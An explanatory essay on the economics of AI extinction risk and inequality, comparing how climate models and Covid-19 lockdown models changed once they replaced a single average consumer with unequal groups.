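The evidence on how views of AI differ by income is mostly about jobs. In a Pew survey of American workers, reported in February 2025, 52% were worried about the future use of AI at work and 36% were hopeful. Lower-income workers were more likely than higher-income ones to expect fewer job opportunities for themselves. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that many people fear losing their own jobs to AI while a majority seem optimistic about its overall effect,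 though answers vary with question wording and age.

This pattern fits the two-group economy quite well, where AI brings gains overall but not to most people. It also fits other explanations. Poorer people may use AI less or have less schooling, and they may dislike any change that threatens a job without having thought about extinction. Under the theory, they would accept more risk than rich people if the gains reached them, and none if they didn't. These questions don't say who will gain, so a difference between income groups can't show whether people fear the technology or being excluded from its gains.

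Income may also be a poor guide to who expects to lose. The occupations that use AI most include programmers as well as customer service staff, and forecasts of which jobs are vulnerable disagree widely, so many people can't yet tell which group they belong to. In the two-group economy, this uncertainty makes voters more willing to go ahead. Someone who thinks they have a one-in-ten chance of becoming an owner accepts a risk of up to 1.6%, just as the planner does. If everyone thought so, they would vote unanimously for an AI with a 1% risk, but nine-tenths of them would vote against it once they knew which group they were in. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* guesses that a real backlash will start when unemployment rises by two percentage points and people blame AI for it, though it calls this threshold arbitrary.

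## What changed when climate and pandemic models dropped the single consumer

Polls don't show what extinction risk a divided public would accept. The closest precedents for estimating that risk with unequal consumers are climate change and Covid-19. In both fields, economists weighed income against a harm that reached nearly everyone, and some later replaced the average consumer with people who differ from one another.

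### Climate damage within regions

Climate economists often express their results as a carbon price, the charge on each ton of carbon dioxide that best balances the cost of cutting emissions against the damage avoided. RICE, a standard model by the economist William Nordhaus, divides the world into 12 regions and gives everybody in a region the same consumption, so it assumes that a banker in Lagos and a farmer in Niger consume the same amount.

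Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues (2015), in *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices*, used World Bank income data to split each region of Nordhaus's model into five equal-sized groups, from poorest to richest. This raised the model's global Gini coefficient from 0.55 to 0.65. They kept nearly all of his other assumptions, including a curvature of 2 and pure discounting of 1.5% a year, and called the new model NICE.

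They then varied who bears the damage. In their example, one person earns $4,000 a year, another earns $40,000, and climate change costs the two of them 5% of their combined income, or $2,200. The last column of the table is an illustrative calculation, at γ = 2, that uses the equally distributed equivalent to find the uniform percentage loss that would be just as bad.

| How the damage falls | Poorer person loses | Richer person loses | As bad as both losing |
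|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to income | $200 | $2,000 | 5% |
| Equally | $1,100 | $1,100 | 26% |
| In inverse proportion to income | $2,000 | $200 | 48% |

When damage is proportional to income, the best carbon price in NICE is very close to the one-consumer price in RICE. When everyone in a region loses the same amount, it is much higher. When damage is inversely proportional to income, it is about as high as RICE's price under the assumptions of the Stern Review, a 2006 British government report that discounted the future far less than Nordhaus did. The dispute between Nordhaus and Stern over discounting had dominated climate economics, and Dennig and colleagues conclude that the distribution of consumption and damage may matter as much as discounting.

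Representing unequal consumption barely changes the recommended emissions cuts if climate damage and the costs of cutting emissions are both proportional to consumption, as *The comparative importance for optimal climate policy of discounting, inequalities and catastrophes* (Budolfson, Dennig and colleagues, 2017) confirms. This follows from the utility function, because if everyone loses 5% of their consumption, the equally distributed equivalent also falls by 5%, however unequal people were to begin with.

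The case for a much higher price depends on how damage is divided between rich and poor, and there is little evidence on this. Dennig and colleagues think that the poor probably lose a larger share of their income than the rich. The one numerical estimate they cite, for tropical storms, implies that someone with 10% more income loses about 4% more. That lies between the first two rows of the table, so the match with Stern's price depends on assuming that the poor lose a much larger share than this estimate implies.

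The unequal model also showed how the poorest people fare, which averages hide. In RICE, average consumption keeps rising in every region even if governments do nothing about emissions. But in NICE, when climate damage is inversely proportional to income, the poorest fifth of Africans don't get richer even under the carbon price that RICE recommends.

### Redistribution instead of a higher carbon price

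Dennig and colleagues tested how much redistribution it would take to defend the single-consumer model on the grounds that governments should choose the carbon price for efficiency and help the poor through taxes. They added a flat tax on everybody's consumption, paid the revenue back in equal amounts within each region, and assumed that the tax did no harm to the economy. When everyone in a region suffers the same loss from climate change, the tax has to be 65%, everywhere and permanently, to bring the best carbon price back down to the one-consumer level. No transfer from the four richest regions to the other eight, however large, could do this.

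RICE normally uses Negishi weights, which give the planner no reason to redistribute. Dennig and colleagues object that these weights also make it irrelevant who suffers the damage. The weights cancel the extra value of a dollar to a poor person, so a ruined harvest in Niger counts the same as an equal dollar loss in Norway.

Kornek, Klenert and colleagues (2021), in *The social cost of carbon and inequality*, study when carbon pricing can be kept separate from redistribution. If national governments redistribute so that inequality between households stays the same, the best carbon prices hardly change. But Kornek and colleagues find that if even one country fails to compensate poor households for disproportionate damage, the social cost of carbon (the damage, in money, from one more ton of emissions) tends to rise globally.

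Several of NICE's builders later modelled paying the compensation by returning carbon tax revenue to citizens in equal amounts. Under the emissions cuts needed to limit warming to 2°C, the poorest fifth of people in each region lose for decades if there is no refund. With the refund, more than half the population in the United States, China and India gains in the near term, and the poorest two-fifths of Indians never lose.

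The refund also leads the planner to cut emissions much faster at first and take longer to eliminate them, because the tax raises the most money when emissions are 55% to 75% below their normal path and nothing once they reach zero. Even if climate change did no damage, the planner would still cut emissions by 50% to 60% to fund the refund.

That last result is a warning for AI, because a planner who can help the poor through only one policy will push that policy further than its own purpose justifies. In the half-poor, half-rich economy, the planner accepted a higher risk of extinction than the average consumer would, partly because it had no other way to help the poor.

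### Whose money measures the damage

Inequality between regions matters even in models that don't split regions into income groups. Anthoff and Emmerling (2016), in *Inequality and the Social Cost of Carbon*, separate aversion to inequality between regions from aversion to inequality over time, and apply both to RICE and another climate model, FUND. In their central estimate, this approach raises the social cost of carbon about 2.5-fold from an American perspective. Losing a dollar does more harm in a poor country than in the United States, so the damage is larger when measured in American dollars. From a poor region's perspective, the figure falls.

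The effect is weaker than in earlier studies that used distributional weights. Similarly, in the two-group economy, concentrated gains lowered the cutoff by less once the planner could be cautious about death without being equally averse to inequality.

Climate damage is also uncertain, and *Risk, Inequality, and Climate Change* (Bernstein, Dennig and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much risk and inequality reinforce each other. In its model, unequal damage raises the best carbon tax by $117 a ton. Only a tenth of that increase comes from the interaction of risk and inequality, which raises the tax when richer regions are less exposed to the damage.

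### Covid-19 with one consumer

Early in the pandemic, Robert Hall, Charles Jones and Peter Klenow (2020) used much the same method that Jones later applied to AI. They asked what share of one year's consumption a planner would give up to avoid all the deaths. In their calculation, death rates vary with age, but everyone has the same consumption. The answer is 41% if the virus would kill 0.81% of the population and 28% if it would kill 0.44%.

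The second figure is easy to reproduce. Each victim loses about 14.5 years of life, and each year is worth 6 years of consumption. Multiplying these by 0.44% gives a loss of 0.38 years of consumption per person. At γ = 2, each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last, so the planner stops at a 28% cut.

This assumes that everybody's consumption falls by the same proportion. If half the population bears the whole cost instead, the planner would accept only a 22% fall in total consumption, in illustrative arithmetic with the same numbers. The limit is 15% if a quarter of the population bears it, and 8% if a tenth does. Concentrating the cost makes protection less worthwhile, even though it avoids the same number of deaths.

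### Who paid for the lockdowns

Lockdowns caused much larger economic losses for some people than for others. In *The Great Lockdown and the Big Stimulus*, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) combined a model of the virus with a model of the American economy in which people differ in income, savings and occupation. They measured each person's loss as the one-time payment that would make up for it, expressed in months of that person's income. For each policy, they reported the number of deaths alongside the range of economic losses, without putting a monetary value on a life, and left readers to decide which combination they preferred.

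Without any lockdown or government support, the average person loses about 2 months' income, because people stay away from shops and workplaces anyway. A two-month lockdown cuts total deaths by about a third and raises the average loss to 3.4 months, though a tenth of people lose less than about 2.2 months' income and another tenth lose more than about 4.5.

Waiters and hairdressers do badly with or without a lockdown, since their customers disappear either way. The lockdown's extra losses fall mainly on people who make ordinary goods and can't work from home. Their earnings fall by 35% with a lockdown and 12% without one. Lawyers and academics lose much less. Across the income scale, people in the middle lose most, because the poorest live largely on government transfers that don't change.

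Transfers helped some households more than others. The American relief package of spring 2020 cut the average loss from 3.4 months' income to 2.7 and left the number of deaths almost unchanged. The poorest third of households ended up better off than if there had been no lockdown and no relief. Middle-income households gained little from the package and would face higher taxes later, so the spread of losses widened. Fu and colleagues also modeled a tax on restaurant meals and on-site work, with the revenue going to the workers most affected. This gave a better average trade-off between deaths and income but made the losses even more unequal.

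### How far the groups disagreed

Fu and colleagues lay out the options without choosing one. In *Health versus Wealth*, Glover, Heathcote and colleagues (2020) divide the population into retired people, workers in essential jobs, and workers in non-essential businesses that the government can close. They calculate the best lockdown for a planner who counts everyone equally, and compare it with what each group would choose.

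In early 2020, with no vaccine expected, the planner closes about 28% of the non-essential sector. At the peak, retired people would close 72% of it and young people 17%. Retired people get most of the health benefit and pay none of the extra taxes. Switching from the actual policy to the planner's is worth about ten times as much to them as to the young. Workers in the two sectors nearly agree, because taxes and transfers spread the cost of the closures between them.

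The young make up 85% of the population, so Glover and colleagues suggest that a majority vote would probably produce lockdowns that are too mild. In the two-group economy, by contrast, the majority was more cautious than the planner.

Glover and colleagues also prove that restrictions reduce welfare more when the taxes that fund compensation discourage people from working. A planner who relies on such taxes therefore chooses milder lockdowns than one who can compensate people without discouraging work. This is strong evidence against choosing the restriction first and settling the compensation later, because the best restriction depends on how much those taxes discourage work.

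### What carries over to AI

The main lesson from climate models is that how a change is distributed matters more than how unequal people were to begin with. The same was true in the half-poor, half-rich economy, where giving all the extra growth to the richer half moved the cutoff for 10% growth much more than the unequal starting incomes did.

Starting inequality still has some effect on AI decisions, whereas it had almost none on carbon prices. Climate models count damage as lost consumption, so they compare one change in consumption with another, and inequality doesn't affect that comparison when everyone's consumption changes by the same percentage. Jones's planner compares consumption with being alive, so inequality moves the cutoff even when everyone's consumption grows at the same rate.

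Whether inequality justifies more or less caution depends on what is concentrated. Climate damage that falls on the poor justifies more caution, while Covid lockdown losses that fall on a few workers justify less. Caution about AI means forgoing economic gains, which matter less to the planner if they would have gone mostly to the rich, so concentrating those gains justifies more caution.

Most of the climate result doesn't carry over to extinction, which wouldn't hit the poor harder than the rich. The interaction that Bernstein and colleagues found also disappears, since everyone is equally exposed. But people would still lose different numbers of years. Covid mostly threatened the old, who wanted strict lockdowns, whereas extinction would take the most years from the young. In Bostrom's calculations, the old should want to hurry AI development.

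Transfers look more promising for AI than for climate or Covid. Glover and colleagues found that transfers could settle a disagreement about income but could do little about one over health, and most of the disagreement over AI in the two-group economy is about income. In that economy, a 20% levy on the owners' gains restored most of the cutoff under equal shares. A climate planner needs a 65% tax because the money has to come from consumption people already have, whereas the AI levy comes from a gain ninety times as large as a worker's whole consumption.

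The pandemic also showed that a government can pay people quickly, since Congress passed the relief package in March 2020, within weeks of the first closures. But much of the relief expired that summer, and it helped middle-income households least. If AI displaces programmers and lawyers, transfers designed for the poorest households could miss many of the people who lose most, and they would need support for decades.

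Economists usually discount future dollars partly because people will be richer. Van der Ploeg, Emmerling and Groom (2022) show in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Intragenerational Inequality under Economic Uncertainty* that this discount should be smaller if growth makes incomes more unequal. The effect could be large with AI. As an illustration, take the earlier lognormal case, in which average consumption grows by 10% a year, γ is 2 and σ² rises by 0.08 a year. Growth alone would lead the average consumer to discount a future dollar by 20% a year. Once rising inequality is included, the discount falls to 12% if people share the dollar in proportion to their consumption. If they share it equally, the dollar becomes 4% more valuable each year, because some of the poorest people keep getting poorer. This supports the idea of a public fund that buys AI shares early and pays every citizen later.

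The size of AI's possible gains is the biggest obstacle to borrowing from these models. In Fu and colleagues' lockdown, output falls by 17% for about two months. For a loss of that size, utility falls only about a tenth more at γ = 2 than under log utility, so economists could argue about lockdowns without settling the curvature of utility. For a tenfold rise in consumption, the gain under log utility is about two and a half times as large as at γ = 2, so they can't do the same with AI.

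Fu and colleagues set the value of a statistical life at around $10 million when workers face a 1-in-10,000 risk of death in a quarter, and around $4 million at 1 in 1,000, a level taken from Alaskan fishing. A tenfold rise in risk therefore raises the pay that workers demand only about fourfold, whereas Jones's utility function implies that pay would rise slightly more than tenfold. People who mind danger less are probably more likely to join a fishing crew, so the crews' wages may understate what everyone else would demand. A 1% risk of extinction is ten times the higher of these risks, well outside the range of these estimates.
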